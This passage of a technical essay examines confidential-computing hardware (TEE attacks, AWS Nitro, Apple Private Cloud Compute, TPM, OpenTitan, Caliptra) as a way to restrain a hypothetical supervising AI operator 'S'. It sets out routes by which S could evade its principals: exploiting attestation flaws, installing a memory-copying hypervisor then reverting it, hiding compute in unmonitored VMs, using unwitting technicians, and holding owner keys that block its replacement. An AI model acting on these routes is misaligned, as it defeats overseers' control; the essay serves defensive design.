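| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; Nvidia's confidential mode indirectly | Secrecy of memory, including keys that sign reports |
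| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 | Intel TDX and newer SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Integrity of memory, and on TDX also the reports |

KU Leuven, which contributed to Battering RAM, had already helped find a related attack in 2024. AMD and Intel fixed that attack in software, but Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still vulnerable. Owners of older servers can't rely on memory encryption to protect them against anyone who has had a few minutes alone with the motherboard. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, leads to the same conclusion for secrets on older Intel machines.

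TEE.fail affects more than the server under attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted signing keys from fully updated machines that Intel's system still treated as trusted. Someone with such a key can sign a report for a machine with no protection at all, perhaps in another country. The researchers also used extracted keys to run AI workloads outside the protection while passing the checks for Nvidia's GPUs. At step 4, the manufacturer therefore relies on nobody having extracted a key from any chip whose reports it would accept.

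DDRop works because the processor can't detect outdated encrypted memory, which still decrypts correctly. On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave their own machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the hardware signed a valid report for it. They also read a victim machine's memory without leaving a trace. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the memory reading worked only in TDX's default mode, so customers should ask for the stronger optional mode. The forged report worked in both modes.

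Manufacturers mostly regard physical attacks as outside what they promised. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that threat models for confidential computing have always excluded them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves Intel's earlier position unchanged. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which apparently concerns Battering RAM. AMD has made at least one exception. It released fixes for the attack described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though that attack also requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. The De Meulemeester team told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing.

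This position is defensible for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. It is less convincing in sales material that promises protection from the provider itself, because the provider has physical access to the machines.

### An operator without hands

These attacks require a circuit board inside the server, and S can't open a server case. But Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. S already has that control, while a thief with a key to the server room would still have to obtain it.

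DDRop requires brief physical access to the machine once, after which the attack runs entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention rogue technicians and tampering during delivery as ways to install the board. An AI that runs a data centre may well order the spare parts and assign the repairs, and a technician could fit a memory module on the AI's instructions without knowing that anything is wrong with the module.

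S would still need a person to carry out a physical attack, and that person might ask questions or remember the job later. If the company has people outside S's control buy the parts, keep the keys to the room and inspect what goes into the servers, physical attacks become much harder for S than for a human administrator who can walk in. Old precautions such as locked cages and cameras work better against an AI than most rules designed for employees.

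Other attacks don't require physical access. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and write the memory of AMD's confidential machines and forge their attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack used only software and worked every time. According to AMD, most of its fixes date from November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum firmware version that a report should show for each processor. Customers can refuse to release secrets to a machine with an older version, which gives S a reason to install the patch promptly.

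*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes two more attacks, which followed in November 2026. Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the startup firmware, along with a device such as a graphics card. An AI that runs a GPU cluster would normally have all three. The researchers could read and change a confidential machine's memory, and they could make a malicious machine present the measurement of a harmless one. In their memory test on one recent AMD chip, the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

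Skyfall needs only privileged software. *SKYFALL* describes how the team recovered data from inside the processor, and The Hacker News adds that this included the key to a test machine's disk. (The researchers had modified that machine to make the key easier to catch.)

AMD treats both as flaws to repair because they fall within what SEV-SNP is supposed to prevent. But it planned to send server makers part of the fix for Mior only in December, about a month after the details became public. Checking firmware versions doesn't help during such a gap, or against a flaw that S finds first and tells nobody about.

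An AI operator without physical access to the servers is therefore in a weaker position than a human who has it, but the difference is smaller than one might hope. Its best route is through software, where it already has the privileges these attacks require and can attempt them any number of times.

### How far to rely on the hardware

Gloria Z is optimistic about protected hardware, though her subject is how governments could verify agreements on AI. Companies already sell private AI services built on it, so they have a commercial reason to fix its flaws. She also argues that privacy and oversight are compatible. Without reading users' conversations, an auditor can check that a published program, with its safety filters and logs, handles all of them.

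A supervisor that cannot read an agent's memory may miss the agent's plans. The principals could partly address this by agreeing on a monitoring program that runs inside A's machine and alerts S only to certain warning signs. S would see the warning without seeing the books, and A's principal could inspect the program's code beforehand.

According to the post, anyone who can use or certify the chip makers' signing keys can produce valid reports without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this dependence on a few vendors perhaps the hardest problem, and outsiders can't yet inspect how those vendors design and make their chips.

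A report also describes only one virtual machine. The hypervisor can start a second one next to it with no monitoring, and neither can see the other. Gloria Z gives a rough calculation for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hides one per cent of them for 100 days, the hidden work comes to

100 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ operations

which is the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. On the cluster, S could put programs of its own in confidential machines, and the hardware that hides A's books from S would hide S's work from the principals.

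Ryan Hurst, a security engineer, is much more sceptical, and argues in Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* that cloud TEEs "do not defeat the operator". He cites an old Microsoft rule that a computer is no longer yours once a bad actor has unrestricted physical access to it. In the cloud, the operator always has that access, and its other software runs on the same chips. A timeline on Unmitigated Risk lists successful attacks on these products in each year from 2023 to 2025.

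Hurst still thinks the technology works well in devices that the user owns, such as security keys and smart cards. In the cloud, he would use it for narrow claims that an outsider can check, such as that a particular program signed a particular certificate. He also prefers a fresh report for every operation, because a report made at startup is weak evidence of what the machine is doing weeks later. Omega likewise attaches a report to each result. Hurst's own system keeps the long-lived keys in separate hardware that the cloud provider doesn't own.

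The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gloria Z also considers today's hardware unacceptably vulnerable if the adversary is a state, and Hurst accepts that this hardware can stop a rogue administrator. I think Hurst's caution is the better guide for an AI supervisor, because S has far more time and access than an ordinary rogue administrator. But his advice to keep secrets on hardware one owns covers only the keys. A must still process the books somewhere, and a confidential machine is clearly better for this than one whose memory S can read at will.

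The manufacturer can combine the two by keeping the payment key in the office device and running A in a confidential machine on the cluster. For each payment, A's machine obtains a fresh report containing a fingerprint of the order, and the device refuses to sign without it. S can no longer get an order signed just by changing A's program, because that would also change the measurement. S could still forge a report after breaking one chip, or mislead A with a false invoice, so the device also needs its daily limit.

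## Clouds built without an administrator login: AWS Nitro and Apple Private Cloud Compute

Confidential virtual machines leave the operator in control of the hypervisor but try to prevent it from using that control to access the data inside them. AWS and Apple have instead given up much of their own access. In 2017 AWS introduced Nitro, a server design that gives its staff no way to log in. In 2024 Apple announced a cloud for AI requests based on the same principle. Human staff write and maintain both systems, but the restrictions are built into the machines, so most of them would restrict an AI just as well.

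### Control cards and a hypervisor without a shell

Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that no account on Nitro has the powers of a "root" user, whereas administrators of most servers can log in to the hypervisor and do as they like.

AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains how the company moved most of the hypervisor's usual work onto separate computers called Nitro Cards. A card normally sits in the same case as the main board and shares its power supply, but it has its own processor and firmware. The cards handle the network, the disks and every command from outside. They also encrypt the customer's disks and network traffic, using keys that are readable only in the cards' memory.

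One card, the Nitro Controller, is the server's hardware root of trust. At power-on it checks its own software, and if anything has changed, the rest of that software stays encrypted and the server goes out of service. Meanwhile, the Nitro Security Chip holds the main processors in reset. The Controller then checks their firmware, lets them start, and supplies the hypervisor on a read-only disk.

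This hypervisor has no network software, no device drivers and no shell for typing commands. It divides memory and processor time among virtual machines, and starts or stops them when the Controller passes on a command. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that no Nitro component opens an outbound connection in production. If hypervisor code tries to contact the cards unprompted, the cards reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

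AWS staff can do maintenance only through a limited set of authenticated and logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. An AI operator could work through such commands, so it would not need a shell. If S had only these commands, it could stop A but could not read or alter A's memory.

S could still impersonate A if it ran the control plane, which sits outside the server and sends the commands to start virtual machines. The thieves at Binance likewise only had to start a program.

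### NCC Group's review

In late 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to examine seven claims about these servers. Four concern access: employees cannot log in to a server, administrative commands cannot reach customer content, employees cannot read encrypted disks, and employees cannot read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every command needs authorisation, that every command leaves a log entry, and that servers run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service.

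*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of NCC's report, finds no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims. In its account of the maintenance commands, an operator's access token works only for particular resources and soon expires, and quotas limit how many resources one operator can affect in a given period. The quotas would be valuable against an AI, which could otherwise issue thousands of commands before anyone looked at the log. The design also rules out special patches for a single customer's machine and emergency procedures for bypassing the controls.

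The consultants worked from interviews with Nitro engineers, documents and shared screens. They did no hands-on testing, and their scope excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, physical security, and a general assessment of the control plane. They say they cannot confirm that AWS built what it described. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS did not design a back door into Nitro, but much weaker evidence about what its servers run today.

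Part of the reasoning also depends on the operators being people. In assessing the claim about signed software, Redford and Kuan conclude that AWS's procedures would stop even a malicious Nitro developer from adding unauthorised functions. They also say that everyone with authority has an incentive to prevent this. AWS would lose customers if its staff could read their data, but S cannot be assumed to have a similar incentive.

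### What AWS has proved about the Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one part of the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices goes through the Engine, and the rest of the hypervisor has to request access from it. AWS announced the Engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on servers with Graviton5, its own Arm processor.

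The proof uses Isabelle/HOL, the program that also checked the seL4 proofs, and runs to about 330,000 lines of models and proofs. Chong, Dockins and colleagues presented it at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. They report proving that the Engine's code does what its specification requires without crashing or misusing memory, that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of the others unchanged, and that an observer learns nothing about a virtual machine's private state beyond what the specification permits.

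To state the last result, write s ≈ t when two states of the server look the same to the observer, even if A's books differ between them. Leaving aside the permitted disclosures, for every verified operation f:

s ≈ t ⇒ f(s) ≈ f(t)

If the two states looked the same before the operation, they look the same afterwards. The same holds for the next operation, so no sequence of verified operations reveals the difference.

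The proof covers creating, running and shutting down virtual machines, but not yet managing devices on the server's internal bus or handling virtual interrupts. Unverified device handling matters for the same reason as seL4's assumptions about devices. The proof assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

The Engine would let S and an outside party divide the work on S's cluster. S could write and install updates to the rest of the hypervisor at any hour, while the outside party signed changes to the Engine. Fewer patches would have to wait until the outside party was available. The outside party would also have to sign the cards' firmware, because the cards hold the keys to A's disks.

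### How an iPhone chooses a server

Apple's devices run small AI models themselves and send harder requests to larger models in Private Cloud Compute (PCC). The server has to read a request to answer it, so ordinary end-to-end encryption between users is not an option. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Apple signs a new version of the server software and enters its measurement in a public log. Anyone can read the log, and Apple can add entries but can't remove one without detection.
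2. A server starts up. Its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, loads a list of the code that Apple has approved for that server. Nobody can add to the list while the server runs.
3. A phone asks for servers and receives a small selection. It checks that each has a valid certificate and an attestation whose measurement appears in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it. The equipment that carries the request has no key.
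5. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's network address. A token shows that the phone may use the service without identifying its owner.
6. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

Apple left remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute. Only metrics that Apple specified in advance can leave a server. Each server also encrypts its data disk with random keys that it discards at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

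The relay and the anonymous token stop an attacker who has broken into one server from steering a particular person's requests to it. This works because Apple has many users. S's cluster has only three principals, and S could probably recognise the manufacturer's traffic by its size and timing.

### What outsiders have found in Private Cloud Compute

Researchers can download the server software and run it in a simulated server on a Mac. They can also check the log for consistency and read the source code of some security components. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an intruder's own code with full privileges, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code.

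Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart the software on Apple's devices and then sent the servers altered tokens. Each device holds a long-lived token and uses it to obtain one-time tokens for individual requests. The team found that:

- a supposedly one-time token worked between two and five times
- the servers accepted one-time tokens that came from another device's long-lived token, although Apple's documentation described a check against this
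- the servers accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out, although the published source code contains a check of that signature
- a value stored with each one-time token could link several requests to the same long-lived token, though only the server handling a request receives everything needed to do so

None of these faults exposed the contents of a request. The missing signature check is still a warning for anyone who relies on published source code, because the code included the check but the live service apparently did not perform it. Apple's builds are also not reproducible, meaning an outsider can't compile the source and get the same file that Apple runs. Inspectors have to work from the finished program, which takes much longer. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

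Dittmar and colleagues also found that earlier requests did not affect later answers. This is the expected result if Apple deletes the data, but a server could also keep a copy without using it in later answers.

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small model of such a service to test this kind of hidden copying. Two server programs each processed 27 photographs. Both had valid attestations and log entries, and they returned identical files. But one program also kept a gradient, a set of numbers that shows how to adjust an AI model to fit the photograph better.

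A gradient may sound harmless, but it can contain the whole picture. Suppose the model's first layer computes yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ from the pixel values xⱼ, and ℓ is the model's error. Then

∂ℓ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂yᵢ)·xⱼ and ∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = ∂ℓ/∂yᵢ

Dividing the first of these by the second gives xⱼ, the original pixel, whenever the second isn't zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered 64 × 64 versions of the photographs almost perfectly from gradients of about 48 kilobytes. At four bytes per value, a colour picture of that size takes 64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes, so the program was in effect keeping a copy of the picture.

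The experiment shows that step 3, like any launch measurement, identifies software without showing what it does. It did not touch Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs. In the real system, someone could find code that did this by examining the published image, and the code would also need a way to get the data out before the next restart.

### The operator's word and the client's check

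AWS also offers attestation, but for the narrower purpose of letting customers verify the state of their own systems, including isolated compartments called Nitro Enclaves. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) points out that users of these compartments still have to assume the hypervisor isn't malicious.

| | AWS Nitro | Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Login for the operator's staff | None | None |
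| What the client can check before sending data | The software in the customer's own virtual machine or enclave | The server's software, against a public log |
| What outsiders can examine | Design papers and NCC's report | Software images, the log and part of the source code |
| Who approves new software for the servers | AWS | Apple |

AWS's customers therefore rely mainly on the company's own claims and a review it commissioned. In conference slides, AWS (2026) calls claims without assurance "veneer security" and lists its service terms, which restrict operator access, as a further assurance. A contract gives customers considerable protection against a company they can sue, but it would bind only the company that deploys S, not S itself.

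PCC's users rely less on Apple's word, but still considerably. Apple designed the chip that signs the attestation and wrote the phone software that checks it. To read requests secretly, Apple would have to subvert the chip or the phone software, or put the software that reads the requests on a public list.

Other companies have chosen different combinations. Google's Private AI Compute runs on Google's own AI chips. At its launch in November 2025, Google relied on an outside auditor's approval of the design and promised further attestation later, so it began closer to Nitro than to PCC. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps the log for WhatsApp's Private Processing, so Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can't rewrite it alone. The log for S's cluster should likewise be on somebody else's machines.

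### S without a login but with the release pipeline

AWS and Apple use software to keep their staff out of running servers, and each company can replace its own software. AWS can replace the hypervisor underneath customers' virtual machines while the virtual machines keep running. Customers barely notice, which helps when AWS has to fix a security flaw quickly.

Suppose the company removes S's logins and gives it only Nitro's maintenance commands, but leaves it in charge of the release pipeline, which builds, tests, signs and installs new software. S changes the hypervisor so that it copies A's memory into a diagnostic file. The pipeline signs the new version, and the servers install it because the signature is valid. A keeps posting invoices throughout. A week later, S installs a version without the change. Nobody has logged in to a server, and the log of maintenance commands shows only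 two ordinary updates.

A supervising AI that runs the whole pipeline is in AWS's position, so NCC's conclusion about malicious developers doesn't cover it. The procedures NCC examined stop one employee from acting against AWS's wishes, but they can't stop AWS itself, and NCC expressly gives no assurance about later changes that AWS chooses or is forced to make.

Suppose the cluster also has a public log like Apple's, and the manufacturer's office computer releases the key to the books only to servers running software in that log. S has to list its altered hypervisor or A can't start work. The entry is permanent, so S can no longer erase this part of the record. Anyone can obtain the image, find the copying routine and warn the principals.

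S might try to show the manufacturer one version of the log and the auditors another. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, from transparency.dev, describes the usual defence, in which independent witnesses check that entries have only been added to the log, then countersign its current state. The office computer would accept only a countersigned version. At least one of the required countersignatures must come from a witness that S doesn't control.

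But listing a bad release doesn't prevent it from running. The office computer would find the altered hypervisor on the list and send the key. From the log entry onward, S could read the books until the image was published and an inspector found the routine in it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish an image, or until the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. If inspection took another two weeks, S could read the manufacturer's confidential records for 104 days before anyone knew.

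The risk of being caught is probably a strong deterrent for Apple, because one secret copying routine would ruin a product it sells on privacy. S has no sales to lose, and the threat of dismissal may not deter it.

Detection also depends on someone inspecting the software. Apple attracts researchers with large rewards and a famous product, but a cluster with three customers would have to pay someone to read every release.

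### Making servers wait for a second signature

The manufacturer can use a log to prevent bad software from being trusted by waiting before it trusts any new release. Its office computer could be set to accept a release only after the image has been public for two weeks and an auditor has countersigned it. The auditor would have to rebuild the image from source, so the cluster needs reproducible builds, which Apple lacks. For an urgent patch, the auditor could countersign sooner, after a narrower inspection of the changes.

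The office computer also needs a minimum version number, because a permanent log still lists old releases, including those with known flaws, and S could reinstall one and break into it. WhatsApp had a milder form of this problem. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reported 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One of the less severe issues was that log entries did not expire. Among the high-severity issues, attestations were not guaranteed to be fresh, which can allow a server to present an old report as current.

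PCC is now an example of one company running the machines while another approves the software. In June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever the servers are. Google can switch the servers off, but if it installed a hypervisor that Apple hadn't approved, iPhones would stop sending them requests.

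Apple supplements confidential computing with other protections to keep Google's staff out, which is sensible given past attacks on Intel's and AMD's designs. It counts the host's software as part of the TCB and applies the same publication rules to it. It also keeps a public ledger of the machines and, for components that could leak user data, requires attestation from chips made by at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

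A company with a supervising AI could copy this arrangement by giving Google's part to S and Apple's part to an outside firm. The manufacturer would still have to trust that firm, as PCC's users have to trust Apple, but neither S nor the firm could read the books just by releasing new software.

### Repairs without a login

AWS's engineers can't log in to a faulty Nitro server and look at whatever seems relevant. AWS acknowledges that in rare cases this prevents them from finding a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS considers this inconvenience worth accepting, and says the lack of login access also means it has to test more thoroughly before each release.

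PCC's restrictions on logging probably make some repairs slower still. Suppose A hangs about once a month for no obvious reason. With a login, S might find the cause in an hour. If only pre-specified metrics can leave the server, and none covers the cause, someone has to write a new metric, get the release approved and wait about a month for A to hang again.

Large clouds can often avoid diagnosing a faulty server by moving its work to another one. A PCC server loses nothing of value in a restart because it is supposed to discard the data from every request. A bookkeeping agent, however, needs last month's invoices, and a restart halfway through posting a payment may leave the books inconsistent. A would have to save its state often, encrypted under a key that the manufacturer controls.

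Those saved copies would also make repairs easier. The manufacturer could load one onto a test machine, remove the confidential entries and ask S to find the fault there. This would follow the request-gated rule, and S would never get access to the working copy.

Removing the logins also makes the release pipeline more tempting to misuse. During a long outage, S could propose a release that temporarily records more of A's activity, and the proposal might be honest. An auditor under pressure to restore service will find it hard to refuse. The principals should decide in advance which data a diagnostic release may collect, and have the office computer withhold the key to the books from any server running such a release.

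## Security chips with an owner: OpenTitan, Caliptra and the TPM

The office computer can withhold the key to the books from a server running an unapproved release, but S can still start that release. To block it, the server must check signatures from the moment it powers on, using code and a trust anchor that S can't change. A hardware root of trust can provide both. Some recent designs also give the chip an owner, whose keys determine what the chip will run. The owner doesn't have to be the server's operator, so S could run the cluster on chips whose owner keys are held by someone else.

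### From fixed code to the operating system

In OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, the first code to run is built into the silicon, and nobody can update it. According to the copy of OpenTitan's documentation hosted by OpenSecura, a Google project, the chip's processor can at first execute only this code. The code reads the next stage as data and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the code makes that stage executable and hands over control. Each later stage does the same for the next. Once the chip's own software is running, it can check the server's main firmware, which can check the hypervisor, and so on up to the operating system.

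Under secure boot, a boot stage runs the next stage's code only if it has an approved signature. Under measured boot, the stage records a fingerprint of that code and then runs it, with or without an approved signature.

### A record that later software cannot undo

Many servers keep this record in a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with special registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only ask the TPM to extend one, an operation that Osborn and Challener (2013) describe. If H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, the rule is:

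new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Suppose a server starts firmware F, then hypervisor V, then operating system O, and the register begins at zero. S replaces V with V′, which copies A's memory.

| Component | Register after an approved start | Register after a start with V′ |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | v₁ = H(0 ‖ H(F)) | v₁, as before |
| Hypervisor | v₂ = H(v₁ ‖ H(V)) | w₂ = H(v₁ ‖ H(V′)) |
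| Operating system | v₃ = H(v₂ ‖ H(O)) | w₃ = H(w₂ ‖ H(O)) |

The firmware measures V′ before V′ runs, so V′ can't prevent the entry. Although the operating system is the same in both cases, w₃ differs from v₃ because it depends on w₂. To hide the change, V′ would have to find an x for which H(w₂ ‖ x) = v₃. With a 256-bit hash, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ guesses, which no computer could make. Restarting the server resets the register to zero, but then the firmware measures the hypervisor again.

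All of this assumes that the firmware reports its measurements correctly. An altered version, F′, could load V′ and send the TPM the fingerprint of V, and the TPM would accept it. As Norbert Pohlmann points out in lecture slides, a TPM measures nothing itself and cannot check what the software measured. F′ can be detected only if something that ran earlier measured it correctly, so S must not be able to change the first code that runs.

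### Refusing code and reporting it

If S tries to start V′ without an approved signature, a server with secure boot won't run it. With measured boot alone, the server starts normally and S can read A's memory at once. The register holds w₃ instead of v₃, but that has no effect until somebody compares them.

Secure boot has a different weakness. It accepts any release with a valid signature and doesn't record which one, so last year's hypervisor with a known flaw still passes. A cluster therefore needs both the signature check, to keep out code that nobody approved, and the measurements, so that the office computer can identify which approved release is running.

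A TPM can also seal a secret, releasing it only when the registers hold chosen values. If the key to a server's disk is sealed to v₃, a server that starts V′ can't decrypt the disk, even if nobody outside reads a report. But every legitimate patch also changes the registers, so someone has to seal the key to the new values before the restart. If S does this, it can seal the key to w₃.

### The TPM's three authorities

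Older TPMs had one owner and in effect one administrator. TPM 2.0, specified in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* (2015), divides the chip's keys and settings into three hierarchies, with separate controls for the platform, the owner and a privacy administrator. The platform hierarchy is for the machine's manufacturer, and in practice the machine's firmware uses it. The owner's hierarchy protects the keys of whoever uses the machine. The endorsement hierarchy contains the chip's identity, and the privacy administrator controls it because a fixed identity could also be used to track the machine.

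An owner who gives up a TPM clears it. The chip then replaces the random seed that the owner's keys depend on, so the next owner can't recover those keys, but it keeps the endorsement seed, which preserves the chip's identity. The platform's firmware can also trigger a clear. Updating the TPM's own firmware requires both a release from the TPM's maker and the platform's authorisation.

None of this lets the TPM's owner decide what the server runs. Even if the manufacturer owned every TPM on the cluster, S could still start any hypervisor. If S also controlled the firmware, it could clear the manufacturer's keys.

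### OpenTitan's creator and owner

OpenTitan does give its owner control over software. It distinguishes the silicon creator, which is responsible for making the chip, from the silicon owner. The creator signs and can later update ROM_EXT, an extension to the fixed code. According to OpenSecura, ROM_EXT checks the next boot stage against the owner's keys. The owner signs that stage and everything above it.

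OpenTitan's draft ownership protocol gives the owner several keys. The owner key signs the chip's configuration, and the protocol suggests keeping it offline in an HSM that only several people together can use. Application keys sign firmware. An unlock key permits a change of owner, and an activate key completes it. A transfer to a particular new owner goes as follows:

1. The current owner signs an unlock command that names the new owner's public key. The command includes a random number from the chip, so nobody can reuse an old command.
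2. The new owner writes a new configuration to the chip and signs it with the new owner key.
3. The new owner installs firmware in the unused half of the chip's storage and restarts the chip.
4. If the firmware starts, the new owner signs an activation command and the chip locks itself to the new keys. If it doesn't, the chip falls back on the old firmware and the new owner can try again.

The chipmaker takes no part in this. An owner can also configure the chip so that nobody can use the unlock key to transfer the chip to another owner, which limits the damage if that key leaks.

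The creator's code and the identity the creator certified survive a transfer of ownership. *Ownership Transfer*, an older OpenTitan specification, has the chip erase the previous owner's storage and generate a new secret, from which it derives a new owner identity for its reports. The newer draft includes an option to erase the previous owner's storage but marks it as not yet implemented, so a careful seller would wipe the chip before the transfer.

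### Caliptra's two signatures

A server's disks, network cards and power supplies contain many chips with their own firmware. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* notes that firmware typically has full access to a system's memory and processors. S could install code beneath the agents in any of these chips. Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers build into such chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project in 2022, according to Microsoft.

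The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, requires both the chip's vendor and its owner to sign Caliptra's firmware. In outline, the chip runs a release only if

vendor's signature valid ∧ owner's signature valid ∧ version number ≥ minimum

The vendor's keys must match a fingerprint stored in the chip's fuses, which are memory cells that can change only once. Storing a fingerprint of the owner's keys there is optional. If those fuses are blank, the chip takes the owner's key from the firmware file. S could then put its own key in the file and sign with it. S would still need firmware that the vendor had signed, but the owner signature check would no longer block firmware the owner hadn't approved. Anyone who checked the chip's report would see S's key.

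CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains that burning the owner's fingerprint into fuses ties the chip to one owner permanently, which makes used servers hard to resell. In a specification for the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data centre hardware, Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia propose two removable keys instead. The code key is used to approve firmware, and the locking key is used to authorise any change to the code key. In the volatile mode, the chip loses the code key whenever it loses power, so other equipment in the server has to supply it again. In the locked mode, both keys stay until the holder of the locking key signs a release. The vendor can also remove them during a repair, though it may let owners disable this ability.

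Hillier and Zhang also consider letting a tenant hold the code key while the device's owner holds the locking key. On the cluster, the three principals could hold the code key as the tenant does. The arrangement fails if S holds the locking key, because S could then replace the code key with its own.

| | TPM 2.0 | OpenTitan | Caliptra with removable owner keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace firmware | The TPM's maker and the platform, for the TPM's own firmware only | The creator for the extension, the owner for everything above it | The vendor and the owner together |
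| Who can transfer ownership | The owner, or the platform by clearing the chip | The holder of the current owner's unlock key | The holder of the locking key, or the vendor during a repair |
| What survives a transfer | The chip's identity | The creator's code and the identity it certified | The vendor's keys and the chip's built-in identity |

Caliptra also addresses the risk that S could use the release pipeline to install an altered version and replace it a week later. Many chips can change firmware without restarting, so Caliptra keeps a cumulative measurement beside the current one and extends it at every change. A chip that went from release A to B to C ends with a different value from one that went straight from A to C. S can even keep the list of changes, because the office computer can replay the list and compare the result with the cumulative measurement. A full restart clears that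 measurement, so the office has to read it often. A server could record changes to its hypervisor in the same way.

### Chips in use in 2026

TPMs are standard in business PCs, and Windows 11 requires one. OpenTitan reached the market in March 2026, when Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced that Chromebooks on sale contained chips made by Nuvoton. Google expected to use OpenTitan later that year in its data centres, which already relied on Google's own security chip, described in Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025).

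Caliptra's progress is harder to judge from outside. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) gave 2026 as the expected date for the first chips containing it. CHIPS Alliance (2025) released version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025, and a year later engineers described their tests of version 2.2. A company buying servers today can easily get a TPM, but should ask the supplier in writing whether the processors contain Caliptra and whether the owner's key can be locked in.

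### Who should hold the owner key

If each server in S's cluster has a root of trust that requires an owner's signature on everything from the firmware to the hypervisor, the effect depends on who can produce that signature.

| Owner key | What S can install alone | An urgent patch | Replacing S as operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| S holds it | Any hypervisor | Takes minutes | Needs S's signature, a vendor's override or new chips |
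| An outside body holds it | Only releases the body has signed | Waits for the body to check and sign | Needs no signature from S |
| S and the outside body must both sign | Only releases the body has signed | Waits for the body, and S must sign too | Needs S's signature |

If S holds the owner key, secure boot protects the cluster from thieves and rival operators but not from S. It also makes S harder to remove. On ordinary servers, the company could dismiss S, wipe the disks and start again. But under OpenTitan's older specification, even the chip's creator can't unlock a chip that has a current owner, so the company would need S's signature before another operator's software could run. Giving S the owner key may be worse than having no owner key.

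An outside body removes both problems but adds a delay, whose length depends partly on the chip. Google presents OpenTitan's ownership transfer as a way to stop relying on a second company's signature, leaving owners "in full control" of their update schedule. With Caliptra, the owner depends on the vendor for firmware repairs, which the vendor can't install without the owner. If the vendor needs six days to write the fix and the outside body needs one to check it, S has to keep the affected machines out of service for a week or accept the risk of running them. OpenTitan's owner also has to wait if the flaw is in the creator's extension.

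Requiring S's signature as well as the outside body's adds less than it seems to, because S can already decline to install a release. It would stop someone who had stolen the body's key, but it would also give S a veto that outlasts its job. Two signers outside S are more useful, for example an auditor and an engineer chosen by the principals. Suppose each can respond within an hour nine times in ten, and their absences are independent. The chance of getting a patch signed within the hour is then

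- one signer: 0.9
- two signers, both required: 0.9² = 0.81
- three signers, any two required: 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

The principals can require two signers to approve each patch and still get patches faster than with a single signer, if they add a third person who can sign. Approval takes longer if all three are asleep at the same time, so the signers should live in different time zones. They also shouldn't all rely on S's summary of the patch, the way Bybit's signers all relied on one web page.

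OpenTitan's owner can list several application keys, and the chip accepts firmware signed with any of them. Listing both the auditor's key and the engineer's key would therefore let either person sign firmware alone. To require both people's approval, they would have to split a single key between them, as cryptocurrency exchanges do with their wallet keys.

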